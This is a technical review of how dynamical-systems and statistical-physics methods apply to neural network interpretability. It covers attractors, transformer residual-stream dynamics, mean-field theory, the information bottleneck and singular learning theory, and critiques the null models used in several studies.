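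On other tasks, networks find more varied solutions. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, trained 400 networks on each of three tasks. One task was to compare the strengths of two pulses separated by a delay. Some networks stored the first pulse at a slow point and others in a limit cycle. Both kinds did well on the training data, but longer delays and stronger pulses made a limit-cycle network's output oscillate. Turner and her co-authors attribute the difference from the earlier study to their choice of tasks and their use of unfamiliar inputs. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found several internal structures for one task, and recommends checking any proposed mechanism across independent training runs.

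A task may not require the solution that every ordinary training run finds. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* describes a task in which a network adds up one of two noisy inputs and ignores the other. All 40 networks trained in the ordinary way used line attractors. The researchers then trained new networks, penalizing them whenever a linear map could predict an ordinary network's activations from theirs. The new networks learned the task with oscillating activity and without fixed-point attractors. In some of the study's harder tests, such networks did better than ordinary ones.

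The study also compared the networks' dynamics, using a method that Mitchell Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method fits a linear rule to the way each network's state changes, then compares the rules, allowing for a rotation of the axes. By this measure, the new networks differed from the ordinary ones far more than the ordinary ones differed from one another. Line attractors therefore hold up as the solution that ordinary training tends to produce for tasks that require a running total, but a brain or a differently trained network could use another.

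### Using a transformer's depth as time

A standard transformer has no such loop, but its residual stream changes from layer to layer:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ)

Some researchers therefore treat the layer number l as time. But each layer has its own weights, so fₗ changes at each step. Layer 6 will usually change a state that layer 5 leaves unchanged, so a fixed point of one layer has no special meaning for the whole network.

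Eigenvalues also become unreliable when each layer applies a different matrix. Suppose one layer turns a small deviation (x, y) into (0, 2x), and the next turns (x, y) into (2y, 0). All the eigenvalues of both layers are zero, so applying either layer twice would remove any deviation. But applying the first and then the second turns (x, y) into (4x, 0), so a deviation in x grows fourfold. This can't happen in the long run near a fixed point of a recurrent network, because the same matrix applies at every step.

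### Rotations and recovery in Llama

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at 64 points, two in each layer. They plotted each coordinate's activation against its rate of change from one point to the next. On average, the path made 10.74 rotations, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They took this as evidence of structured computation.

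But the rotations are probably an artifact, because any quantity plotted against its own rate of change turns in the same direction whenever it rises and falls. A random walk with 64 points makes about 11 rotations on average, if its rate of change at each point is estimated from the points on either side. Shuffling breaks the link between an activation and its rate of change, so a random walk would have outperformed this null model too.

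Fernando and Guitchounts also intervened on the residual stream, replacing it with points from a grid in the plane of its two largest directions of variation, and followed its path through later layers. After replacements in the middle layers, the path tended to return towards its normal course. They compared this behaviour to an attractor. The result suggests that later layers can compensate for a disturbance, as McGrath and colleagues had already found by ablating attention layers. The evidence for an attractor is weaker, because the test used one prompt and the replacement also removed the prompt's information outside the plane. Fernando and Guitchounts note that the model might respond differently to smaller changes.

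### A better null model

A later study by the same two researchers, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026), has a much stronger control. They calculated the matrix J for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They could also analyse OLMo before training, because its developers had released the starting weights.

They found that about 98% of the eigenvalues are complex, which they interpret as a sign that the models process information through rotations. However, a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% are complex. The 98% figure is therefore not evidence of anything the models learned.

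Their main result is more informative. They multiplied the matrices of all the layers to estimate how a small change at the first layer would affect the last. In Llama, such changes effectively survived in about 7 of 4,096 directions. In OLMo, the number was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards. Training therefore reduced the number about eightfold, although it was already small before training.

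They then altered the matrices to find the cause. A matrix can stretch some deviations far more than its eigenvalues suggest, as both layers in the example above do. Removing this extra stretching from every layer of Llama while keeping the eigenvalues raised the effective number of directions from 7.1 to 45.4. The same change had little effect on untrained OLMo. They changed only the calculated matrices, not the running model, so how Llama's text would have changed is unknown. They also calculated each matrix for a single token without context, which leaves out everything attention brings in from other tokens.

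Testing the untrained network also prevented the easy mistake of attributing one effect to learning. The team grouped residual stream coordinates whose activations were correlated, and these groups accounted for more of the structure in J than random groups of the same sizes. This effect was strongest before training.

### Koopman analysis

Another way round the changing weights is to look for a single rule that fits every layer. In 1931 Bernard Koopman showed that a nonlinear rule becomes linear if we follow functions of the state instead of the state itself. Squaring a positive number is nonlinear, for example, but it always doubles the number's logarithm. Most systems need infinitely many such functions, so in practice researchers use approximations. The simplest, dynamic mode decomposition, finds the matrix A that best predicts each recorded state from the one before:

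hₗ₊₁ ≈ A hₗ

*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) fitted one such matrix for each of 57 exam subjects, using all the layers of Qwen2.5-3B. On five subjects chosen at random, the average error was 19.0%. Predicting that the next layer would change nothing gave an error of 24.5%, so most of the apparent accuracy comes from each layer changing the stream only a little. The fit failed completely at the first layer and was best in the middle of the network. A nonlinear version had an error of at least 64%.

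These errors are for single steps that start from the true state. An error of about 10% was enough to spoil the linearised sentiment network when it ran through a whole review, so a good one-step fit does not justify treating A as the rule the transformer follows.

Kayal and Dashti also used the main directions of each matrix as a "fingerprint" of the subject. A subject's closest match belonged to the same broad category 72% of the time, compared with 24% by chance. But they did not test whether the average activations for each subject would match categories as well, and they did not intervene on the directions. Without those tests, the fingerprints are evidence only that activations contain information about the topic, which a probe could also have shown.

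### Tokens as time

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) tracked the last layer's activations from one token to the next while Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters wrote out their reasoning. Anderson measured the cosine between successive steps, which is positive if the path continues in roughly the same direction and negative if it turns back. The cosine was about −0.4 for law, science, code and mathematics at both sizes. Anderson concluded that reasoning in transformers oscillates rather than flowing smoothly towards attractors, and suggested that attention and MLP layers push in opposite directions.

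A sequence of unrelated points gives almost the same value. If the states h₁, h₂ and h₃ are independent and vary equally, the steps h₂ − h₁ and h₃ − h₂ share h₂ with opposite signs, and their expected cosine is about −0.5. A value of −0.4 therefore suggests that successive states are only slightly related, which is unsurprising when they belong to different words. The agreement across subjects and model sizes does not rule this out, since unrelated points would also give similar values each time. Shuffling the tokens would be a suitable null model.

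Attention also makes tokens an awkward kind of time, because the next activation depends on all the earlier tokens and not only on the current state. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, examined the consequences in one-layer transformers trained on physical systems with known equations. A steady oscillation follows the rule

yₜ₊₁ = 2cos(ω)yₜ − yₜ₋₁

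which has a minus sign. A single attention head takes a weighted average of past values, and its weights can't be negative, so without help from other parts of the network it smooths such signals too much. This result says something new about transformers because the researchers knew the correct rule and could identify the part of the architecture that conflicted with it.

### Models that reuse their layers

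Some newer language models do apply one rule repeatedly. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters that passes its activations through the same block of layers many times before it predicts the next token. The block also receives the processed prompt e on every pass:

h ← F(h, e)

Because F and e stay the same, fixed points and eigenvalues have their usual meaning again. The fixed points can differ between prompts, just as a recurrent network's fixed points can depend on the value of a constant input. Geiping and colleagues plotted the paths of the activations and found that for many tokens they settled at a point, while for others they circled or kept drifting.

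Latent-reasoning models meet the conditions less fully. In a design that Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in late 2024, the model feeds its last activation vector back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. The weights are the same on every pass, but attention can read all the earlier vectors. The state therefore includes those vectors and grows with each pass, so the last vector could stay the same while the rest of the state changed.

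A looped model can reach a fixed point without having learned anything. If a loop always brings any two states closer together by at least some fixed proportion, it has exactly one fixed point for each prompt, even if its weights are random. Such a loop can't contain a line attractor or several separate memories. Studies that treat fixed points as evidence of learning therefore need a looped model with random weights as a null model.

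Eigenvalues would also make interventions on these models more informative than the ones on Llama. A small push along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.99 should keep about 72% of its size after 32 passes, but only about 3% if the eigenvalue is 0.9. A researcher can push the state in each direction, measure how much of the push is left, and check whether the model's answer changes.

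## Describing training with statistical physics

The dynamical methods above take a network's weights as given. To study how training produces those weights, researchers have often turned to statistical physics, which predicts the behavior of a system with very many parts by averaging over them. For example, a physicist can calculate the pressure of a gas this way without tracking individual molecules.

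### How far differences travel through a random network

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, calculated what a network does to its inputs before training, while its weights are still random. Suppose each layer has N neurons, the weights come from a normal distribution with variance σ_w²/N, and each neuron also adds a random constant, its bias, with variance σ_b². Every neuron then adds up many independent random terms, so the sums across a wide layer follow a bell curve. The variance q of this curve in one layer determines the variance in the next:

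q ← σ_w² E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b²

Here φ is the activation function and E is the average over a standard normal variable z. Physicists call this a mean-field theory because it replaces the influence of individual parts with their average. In networks with the smooth activation function tanh, q often reached a constant value q* within four layers.

Poole and colleagues then followed two almost identical inputs. On average, each layer multiplies the squared distance between them by

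χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²]

where φ′ is the slope of φ. If χ is below 1, the network is in the "ordered" phase, and all inputs end up at nearly the same point. If χ is above 1, the network is in the "chaotic" phase, and inputs that started out almost identical move apart. Between the two phases lies the edge of chaos, where χ = 1. Depth works as time here, although it was a poor substitute for time in trained transformers. The layers have different weights, but all the weights come from the same distribution, so the average factor is the same at every layer.

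Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned this into a prediction about training. In the ordered phase, differences between inputs shrink exponentially with a depth scale of

ξ = −1 / ln χ

This is the same formula as for the time constant of an eigenvalue. For χ = 0.9, ξ is about 9.5 layers. The squared gradients that training sends back from the output also change by a factor of χ per layer, so they vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. Schoenholz and colleagues therefore expected a network to be trainable only if it was not much deeper than ξ.

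They tested this on fully connected networks with 10 to 300 layers, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Networks learned if they had fewer than about 6ξ layers, which is about 57 layers when χ = 0.9. This limit did not depend in any obvious way on the dataset, the training time or the optimisation method. After 6ξ layers, a difference between inputs has shrunk about 400-fold, but the theory does not explain why the limit is six depth scales.

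The theory also predicted that even a tiny amount of dropout would remove the edge of chaos and limit the trainable depth. Dropout switches off different activations on each pass, so the same input no longer gives identical results. With 1% of activations switched off, the limit was about 100 layers.

### Ten thousand layers

In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018), Xiao, Bahri and colleagues extended the theory to convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same small filter at every position. They used it to train networks with 10,000 layers, without the residual connections or normalisation that very deep networks usually need. These networks reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10.

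Setting χ to 1 was not enough, because χ is an average. A layer can have χ = 1 and still stretch some directions and squash others, and these distortions build up with depth. Xiao and colleagues avoided this with orthogonal weights, which leave all lengths unchanged. A 4,000-layer network with ordinary random weights was still below 60% accuracy on MNIST after 90,000 training steps, while one with orthogonal weights reached 95% after 10,000.

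They also had to choose initial filters that did not blur the image from layer to layer. With blurring filters, very deep networks could still fit every training image in CIFAR-10, but their test accuracy fell as they got deeper. A network with 2,048 layers got only about 70% of the test images right.

Even with the best initial weights, test accuracy stopped improving beyond tens or hundreds of layers. The theory predicts whether training can get started, but it does not predict how well the trained network will perform or explain what it learns. The value of χ depends only on the activation function and the two variances, so it is the same whether the network will be trained on digits or photographs.

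Interpretability researchers can still use the theory when they choose a random network as a null model. If a deep random network is in the ordered phase, its layers remove almost all differences between inputs, so a probe on the trained network would easily outperform a probe on the random one. The comparison is fairer if the random network passes information through its layers.

### Finite widths and transformers

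The original theory is exact only for infinitely wide layers. Caesar (2026) calculated the correction for real widths in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, and resolved a disagreement between earlier calculations, which had found no shift in the edge of chaos, and simulations, which had found one.

A typical network can behave differently from the average over many networks. Suppose each layer multiplies a squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average squared distance over many networks stays the same, but in a typical network it shrinks by about 1% every two layers, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. A few networks with many factors of 1.1 keep the average up. Since people train one network at a time, they need the typical value.

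For tanh networks with a bias variance of 0.05, the correction raises the best weight variance by about 8/N, and its effect builds up over many layers. With 64 neurons per layer, the median squared gradient fell to 8% of its original size over 96 layers at the old edge of chaos, but only to 83% at the corrected one. Caesar also turned the correction into a rule for setting initial weights. Compared with the standard rules at default settings, this rule made shallow networks slightly more accurate and deep networks much more accurate on MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures.

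Researchers have also adapted mean-field theory to transformers. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) calculates which initial settings make a transformer of a given depth trainable, including the minimum strength of the skip connections that carry the signal past each layer. Alekseev's *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) studies designs that replace the usual normalisation with a function like tanh. Gradients grow much faster with depth in these designs than in standard transformers, which explains why the designs can need careful tuning. Mean-field theory therefore remains useful under stated conditions, chiefly that layers are wide and weights are still close to their random starting values.

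### The loss as a spin glass

Another theory from physics compared the loss to the energy of a spin glass, a magnetic material in which some pairs of atoms, distributed at random, tend to point the same way and others tend to point in opposite directions, so no arrangement suits every pair. In 2015 Anna Choromanska and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, the loss of a ReLU network has the same mathematical form as this energy. Results from physics imply that, in a large network, almost all local minima have a loss close to the lowest possible. This would explain why training from different random weights usually gives similarly good networks.

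The team acknowledged that its assumptions are unrealistic. One is that the input does not affect which paths through the network are active. In a real ReLU network it does, and without this the network could compute only linear functions. Another is that each path receives its own independent input, whereas in reality every pixel feeds a huge number of paths. The conclusion may still be roughly right, but the spin-glass argument is not good evidence for it. Mean-field theory started from a much more realistic assumption, that the weights are random, which is true of an untrained network.

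### Does training compress information?

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) used the information bottleneck to describe training. For each layer T, they measured the mutual information I(T;Y), which is the number of bits the layer's activations reveal about the correct label Y, and I(X;T), the number of bits they reveal about the input X.

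They reported that training has two phases. First the network fits the data, and I(T;Y) rises quickly. A much longer compression phase follows, in which I(X;T) slowly falls. They attributed compression to the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which estimates gradients from small batches of examples. Once the average gradient is small compared with this noise, the weights drift almost at random, and they argued that this drift removes unneeded details of the input. If they were right, compression could help explain why networks do well on new data.

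If a network has no internal noise and every input gives different activations, the activations always identify the input exactly, so I(X;T) cannot fall. *Information Theoretic Interpretation of Deep learning* (2018) lists the related objection that mutual information between continuous quantities is in general not well defined. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that I(X;T) changed because they sorted the activations into bins and treated all values in a bin as equal.

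A single neuron shows what binning can do. Suppose four equally common inputs give it the sums −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and training then makes its weights four times larger. With bins 0.5 wide, the estimates are:

| Neuron | Activations before | Estimate | Activations after | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | −0.76, −0.46, 0.46, 0.76 | 2 bits | −0.999, −0.964, 0.964, 0.999 | 1 bit |
| ReLU | 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.5 bits | 0, 0, 2, 4 | 1.5 bits |

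The tanh neuron appears to lose a bit of information because its activations pile up near −1 and 1, but all four activations are still different, so no information is lost.

In 2018 Andrew Saxe and colleagues traced the reported compression to the way tanh flattens at both ends. Networks with ReLU neurons, which most practical networks used, learned without a clear compression phase. The team also found compression in tanh networks trained without gradient noise, which contradicts the claim that this noise causes compression. They did find that networks can discard information irrelevant to the task, but the networks did so while fitting the data, not in a later phase.

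Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby disputed these results during the paper's public review, arguing that ReLU networks also compress when the information is estimated properly. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reprints their original summary, including its description of two distinct phases.

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues added a little noise to the activations, which makes I(X;T) meaningful, and developed a reliable way to estimate it. They found that the information falls when activations for inputs of the same class cluster together. In the table, noise of about 0.1 would make −0.999 and −0.964 hard to tell apart. The earlier binned estimates had tracked the same clustering. Goldfeld and colleagues also found new evidence that compression may not cause networks to do well on new data.

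The clustering is real, at least in the networks studied, but the apparent loss of information in noiseless networks is an artifact of binning. Evidence that a separate compression phase explains good performance is weak, because whether the phase appears depends on the activation function and on how information is estimated.

### Counting the directions that matter

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory combines Bayesian statistics with algebraic geometry and ideas from physics. It starts from the fact that many different sets of weights can produce exactly the same network behaviour. For example, if a network's output depends only on the sum of two weights u and v, raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the output unchanged.

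The theory measures this freedom by volume. Take a trained network and consider all nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above its own. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^λ

and λ is the local learning coefficient. For the loss (u + v)², the condition (u + v)² < ε describes a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½ even though there are two weights. Other losses with two weights give different values:

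| Loss | Region with loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | A disc with area πε | 1 |
| u² + v⁴ | An oval with area proportional to ε^(3/4) | ¾ |
| (u + v)² | A strip with width proportional to √ε | ½ |

If all d weights matter in the ordinary way, λ is d/2. Each direction in which the weights can move freely lowers λ by ½. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time we halve the permitted error.

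### Sudden learning as a phase transition

The coefficient also appears in a formula for free energy. In physics, free energy combines a state's energy with the number of ways its parts can be arranged. Ice has lower energy than water, but water molecules have more possible arrangements, so ice wins below 0°C and water above it. In the theory, loss takes the place of energy, and the volume of suitable weights takes the place of the number of arrangements. After n training examples, the free energy of a group of similar solutions is approximately

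F = nL + λ ln n

where L is their loss. The lower F is, the more probable they are under Bayesian statistics. If two groups have equal loss, the one with the lower λ is more probable.

Suppose solution A is simple but inaccurate, with L = 0.10 and λ = 10, and solution B is accurate but complicated, with L = 0.05 and λ = 50. With few examples, A has the lower free energy because its λ is smaller. As n grows, the difference in loss matters more. At 7,000 examples, A is still about 60 times as probable as B, but at 7,200, B is about 110 times as probable as A. A small increase in data switches the preferred solution, much as a small increase in temperature can melt ice.

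Some researchers see this as an explanation for sudden learning. But the formula describes what happens as the amount of data grows, whereas a network can improve suddenly while training repeatedly on the same data. The formula also assumes Bayesian statistics, and Wang and Murfet write that the link to gradient descent "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem". Nor is a sudden rise in accuracy enough evidence of a phase transition, because in the network that learned modular addition, the mechanism began forming gradually long before accuracy jumped.

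### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead sample weights near the trained ones, w*, choosing each w with a probability proportional to

exp(−τL(w) − |w − w*|² / 2r²)

A larger τ favours weights with low loss, and a smaller r keeps them closer to w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = τ · (average loss of the samples − L(w*))

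For the loss (u + v)² and a very large r, the average loss of the samples is 1/(2τ), so the estimate is ½, which is correct.

The settings matter, however. If the loss is a simple bowl near the trained weights, the estimate is

λ̂ = ½ Σ τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ)

with one term for each direction, where μ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. For (u + v)², μ is 4 in one direction and 0 in the other. With τr² = 100 the estimate is 0.499, but with τr² = 0.25 it is only 0.25. A large τr² counts the directions that matter, while a small one adds up their curvatures.

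The sampling method is usually stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which moves the weights slightly down the gradient and adds random noise at each step.

### Stages in a network that sorts numbers

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used the coefficient to mark stages in the training of small language models. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, applied it to an even simpler network, a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that learns to sort ten numbers between 0 and 50. They found three stages:

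| Stage | Loss | Estimated coefficient | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial learning | Falls steeply | Rises quickly | Begin to copy numbers |
| Overlapping heads | Fairly constant | Fairly constant | Copy overlapping ranges of numbers |
| Splitting the numbers | Falls again | Falls | Copy separate ranges |

The fall in the last stage suggests that dividing the numbers between the heads is a simpler solution. The fall also happened without weight decay, which people often credit with making networks simpler. But the rank of the heads' weight matrices, which takes much less compute to calculate, began to fall at the same time. The coefficient described the change in this network reasonably well, although researchers could have detected it without the coefficient.

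### Susceptibilities and choosing what a network learns

A magnet's susceptibility is how much its magnetisation changes in a weak external field. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) treated a small change in the training data as the field and part of a network as the magnet. For a component such as an attention head, they sampled only that component's weights and measured how the overall loss varied together with the loss on a particular token:

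χ = −Cov(overall loss, loss on the token − overall loss)

This χ is unrelated to the χ of mean-field theory. A negative value, adjusted for the head's average, suggests that the head helps predict the token, and a positive one suggests that it hinders the prediction.

Baker and colleagues applied this to a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. The main patterns in the susceptibilities across tokens separated induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, from the other heads. If "the cat" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "cat" after the next "the". However, the largest pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, so most of the differences between heads were in the remaining 5% and 1%.

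Wang and Murfet tested whether these small differences were useful. They gave the tokens that the method linked to induction 0, 2 or 4 times their normal weight in training, and trained four new models for each setting. With zero weight, induction heads hardly formed. With extra weight, they formed earlier, and models with the fourfold weight often had three instead of the usual one or two. The method had therefore found training data that the heads depend on. A simple search for repeated sequences might have found much of the same data, so the experiment does not show that susceptibilities are needed to find it.

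Their second experiment was more demanding. Networks had to judge whether brackets were correctly nested, but the training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could thus get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to choose extra examples that should raise the learning coefficient of one solution and so make it less likely. They then trained 100 networks on each set of data and tested them on the sequences they had left out:

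| Training data | Intended effect | Average accuracy on the left-out sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 31% |
| With "almost nested" sequences | Favour counting | 0.4% |
| With "almost equal" sequences | Favour nesting | 49.7% |

Both changes shifted the results in the intended direction, and the first made every network learn the counting solution. The second worked because the extra examples lowered the coefficient for both solutions, and more for nesting, although they were expected to raise it for counting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for the theory, which describes very small changes. The experiment is good evidence that the coefficient is related to which solution a network learns, but the theory did not fully predict how the data would affect the coefficient.

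### Testing the theory against a circuit

In larger language models, researchers had little to compare the coefficient with, because nobody had independently established what the measured components did. In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun made such a comparison in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, using Pythia-1B, a language model whose developers had released 154 checkpoints, or copies saved during training. The model's 144 components are 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs.

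The task was to predict the next closing bracket in nested sequences with four types of bracket. The finished model got only 59.5% right, mostly because it predicted another opening bracket, which was usually allowed. When it had to choose among the four closing brackets, it was right 86% of the time.

Ji and colleagues first found a circuit of 26 components without using the theory. Some components encode the brackets, some track which are open, and others compute which must close next. To check this, the team removed the 24 dimensions that seemed to record the open brackets. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing 24 random dimensions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

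They then measured how much ablating each component changed the model's predictions at every checkpoint. They also measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the component's weights, summed over all directions, which is what the learning coefficient estimate reflects when τr² is small. If the theory and the circuit analysis describe the same thing, this curvature should increase as the model comes to depend on the component.

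The team compared the changes in the two measures from one checkpoint to the next, after accounting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median rank correlation across the 144 components was 0.51, and it was positive for 97% of them. But most of this was a trend shared across the model:

| Change in a component's curvature, compared with the change in | Median correlation |
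|---|---|
| Its own ablation effect | 0.51 |
| The median ablation effect of all components | 0.50 |
| The ablation effect of another component chosen at random | 0.26 |

Curvature therefore indicates when the model as a whole is changing, but is little help in identifying which component is responsible. Without the second row, the analysis would have made the theory look much more successful at finding circuits than it was.

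When τr² is large, the estimate counts directions, which is closer to the theory's definition of λ. This count was more specific to each component. Changes in the count correlated at 0.47 with changes in the ablation effect for components outside the circuit, but only at 0.09 for those in it. Ji and colleagues explain that the circuit's components became more influential along directions that already mattered, which adds to the total curvature but not to the count.

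Another measure, specific to each component, had a correlation of 0.97. It measures how sharply the predictions change when the component's output is made slightly larger or smaller. Changing the output this way is itself a weak intervention, so the high correlation mainly shows that weak interventions predict the effects of strong ones. The measure is useful for finding important components, but it is not much of a success for singular learning theory.

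Redundant components caused the same difficulty as in ablation studies. Removing all eight first-layer heads together did far more damage than the summed damage from removing each one alone. The heads' total curvature followed the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not the joint effect (0.03).

The results also depended on the text. In the finished model, components with a higher estimated coefficient tended to have larger ablation effects on the artificial bracket sequences, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.16 for brackets in natural text, although the team had not established the circuit for that kind of text.

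### How far the sampler moves the weights

The learning coefficient describes the region immediately around the trained weights, so the samples used to estimate it must stay close to them. For the main comparison, Ji and colleagues kept only samples that left the model's predictions almost unchanged. They also ran the usual sampler, with settings from its standard software, on five components and the whole model at each of four checkpoints. It typically moved the weights by three to seven times their normal size, and no run ended close enough to preserve the predictions. With the smaller step size, at least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative, although a true learning coefficient cannot be.

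In an earlier set of runs with different settings, the whole model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6, about what uniform guessing among all its tokens would give. Making r smaller did not solve the problem, because once r was small enough to preserve the predictions, the samples depended almost entirely on r rather than on the loss.

Within the region that preserved predictions, curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate, with the remainder typically 0.03% of the total. The local estimate therefore added almost nothing to a standard measure of curvature in this model, even though the theory's main attraction is that it also covers cases where curvature is not enough.

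This test covers only one model and one artificial task, so we don't yet know whether the coefficient is useful for finding circuits in large language models. The results from small transformers may not have the same fault, because their samplers used different settings on much smaller networks. Wang and Murfet's retraining experiments also support their measurements, whether or not the sampler estimates λ correctly. But a study that reports a learning coefficient should also report how far sampling moved the weights and how much the predictions changed.

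## Proposed criteria for when a method transfers

Researchers took both mean-field theory and the spin-glass theory of the loss from statistical physics. Mean-field theory predicts how deep a network can be and still train, but the spin-glass theory rests on assumptions that real networks violate. A method's success in its home field is therefore not enough to show that it will work on networks. Philosophers of science have studied what else matters when scientists borrow methods from other fields, and interpretability researchers have proposed rules for their own field.

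### Checking the assumptions behind the mathematics

*Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines* (Humphreys, 2019) uses the word "template" for a piece of mathematics that scientists apply to different subjects. Scientists often choose a template because a new system resembles one where it worked before. Humphreys argues that this resemblance is only a hint, and that the transfer is justified if the assumptions used to derive the template also hold in the new system.

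One of his examples is preferential attachment, a model of how networks grow. Each new node links to an existing node i with probability

kᵢ / Σⱼ kⱼ

where kᵢ is the number of links that node i already has. A node with 30 links is therefore ten times as likely to gain the next one as a node with 3. This produces a power law, in which a few nodes have a very large number of links. Derek de Solla Price applied the model to citations between scientific papers in 1976. In 2005 Sidney Redner checked the assumption directly on over a million citations in *Physical Review*, and it held for papers with up to 100 citations.

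Other researchers applied the model to the World Wide Web, where the evidence for it is much weaker. Other processes also produce power laws, so finding one does not show how a network grew. The Fourier peaks in number embeddings raised the same problem, because even a simple count of how often numbers occur in text has them.

In *Model Transfer in Science*, a survey of this literature, Herfeld objects that Humphreys leaves out the commitments of the people who adopt a template. Economists, for example, tend to accept models that fit their idea of equilibrium and resist others that are just as general and easy to compute. This is a good objection to Humphreys's account of why templates spread, but it does not affect his standard for when a transfer is justified.

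Knuuttila and Loettgers (2023), in *Model templates*, argue that scientists borrow general concepts along with the mathematics, and that these concepts suggest where to apply it. They discuss the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of spin glasses, which gives the material's energy as

E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ

Here Sᵢ is +1 or −1, depending on which way atom i points, and Jᵢⱼ sets whether atoms i and j tend to align. The conflicting tendencies create many local minima. In 1982 John Hopfield used the same idea for an artificial network that stores memories. Each memory is a minimum, and a network that starts from a damaged version of a memory settles into a nearby minimum. Along with the equation, the field borrowed concepts such as phase transitions.

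Hopfield could make the assumptions true because he designed the network and gave it symmetric connections. Interpretability researchers have to take a trained network as it is. Humphreys's standard matters more for them, because shared concepts can make a bad transfer look attractive. The spin-glass theory of the loss, for example, used many of the same concepts as Hopfield.

### When a tool becomes a theory

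Scientists can also turn a tool into a theory of what they study. Gigerenzer (1991), in *From Tools to Theories*, found this pattern in psychology. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone used two overlapping bell curves to model how people compare two stimuli. His model was mathematically equivalent to what psychologists now call signal detection theory, but he did not think of the mind as a statistician choosing between hypotheses. By 1955 more than 80% of experimental articles in leading psychology journals used statistical tests. Around that time, psychologists began to describe hearing a faint tone as a statistical decision in which the mind weighs false alarms against misses.

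Gigerenzer warns that such theories can take on researchers' habits that are unrelated to the mathematics. Astronomers in the 19th century used tests similar to significance tests to reject outlying data, assuming that the theory was correct. Psychologists later used significance tests to reject hypotheses, assuming that the data were correct, and they built this assumption into their models of the mind. In the same way, a researcher who uses sparse autoencoders every day may come to think that a network stores a dictionary.

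Gigerenzer also argued that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in their research on errors in judgement, had inherited the belief that statistics gives only one right answer to a problem. They replied in 1996 that he had misrepresented their position and ignored evidence that people also make large, systematic errors about frequencies. Gigerenzer accepts that beginning as a tool does not make a theory wrong, and signal detection theory, which began that way, is still standard in psychology. But a theory's origin as a tool is a reason to check which parts of it the evidence supports.

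### Rules from interpretability research

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, argue that interpretability researchers often find where something happens and treat that as an explanation. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits speech depends on, but they understood what those circuits did much better once they had proposed the computational steps involved. Vilas and colleagues recommend describing the problem a network solves, the algorithm it uses, the basic operations in that algorithm and the parts of the network that carry them out. Each description then limits what the others can be.

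They also recommend severe tests, meaning tests that a claim would probably fail if it were false. A comparison with random networks can be one such test.

Neuroscience can offer only limited guidance, because neuroscientists have not solved the problem either. In The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026), the neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky writes that tracing signals from part to part worked well for the retina and birdsong, but that many complex behaviours have been hard to explain this way.

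Hu and colleagues arrange their principles as a series of questions that researchers can return to as evidence comes in:

1. Which object explains the behaviour: a neuron, a feature, a circuit or a whole population?
2. Does the network use the information found there?
3. What does the object do with it?
4. How do the different parts depend on one another?
5. What stays the same in other networks and conditions?

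They add that every answer depends on how the researcher measured it. For the third question, they advise stating which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone. The answer to the fifth question can require revisiting the first. For example, the subspaces that sparse autoencoder entries occupy are more reproducible across training runs than the entries themselves, so the subspace may be the better object of study. These principles help more with interpreting an existing result than with choosing a tool.

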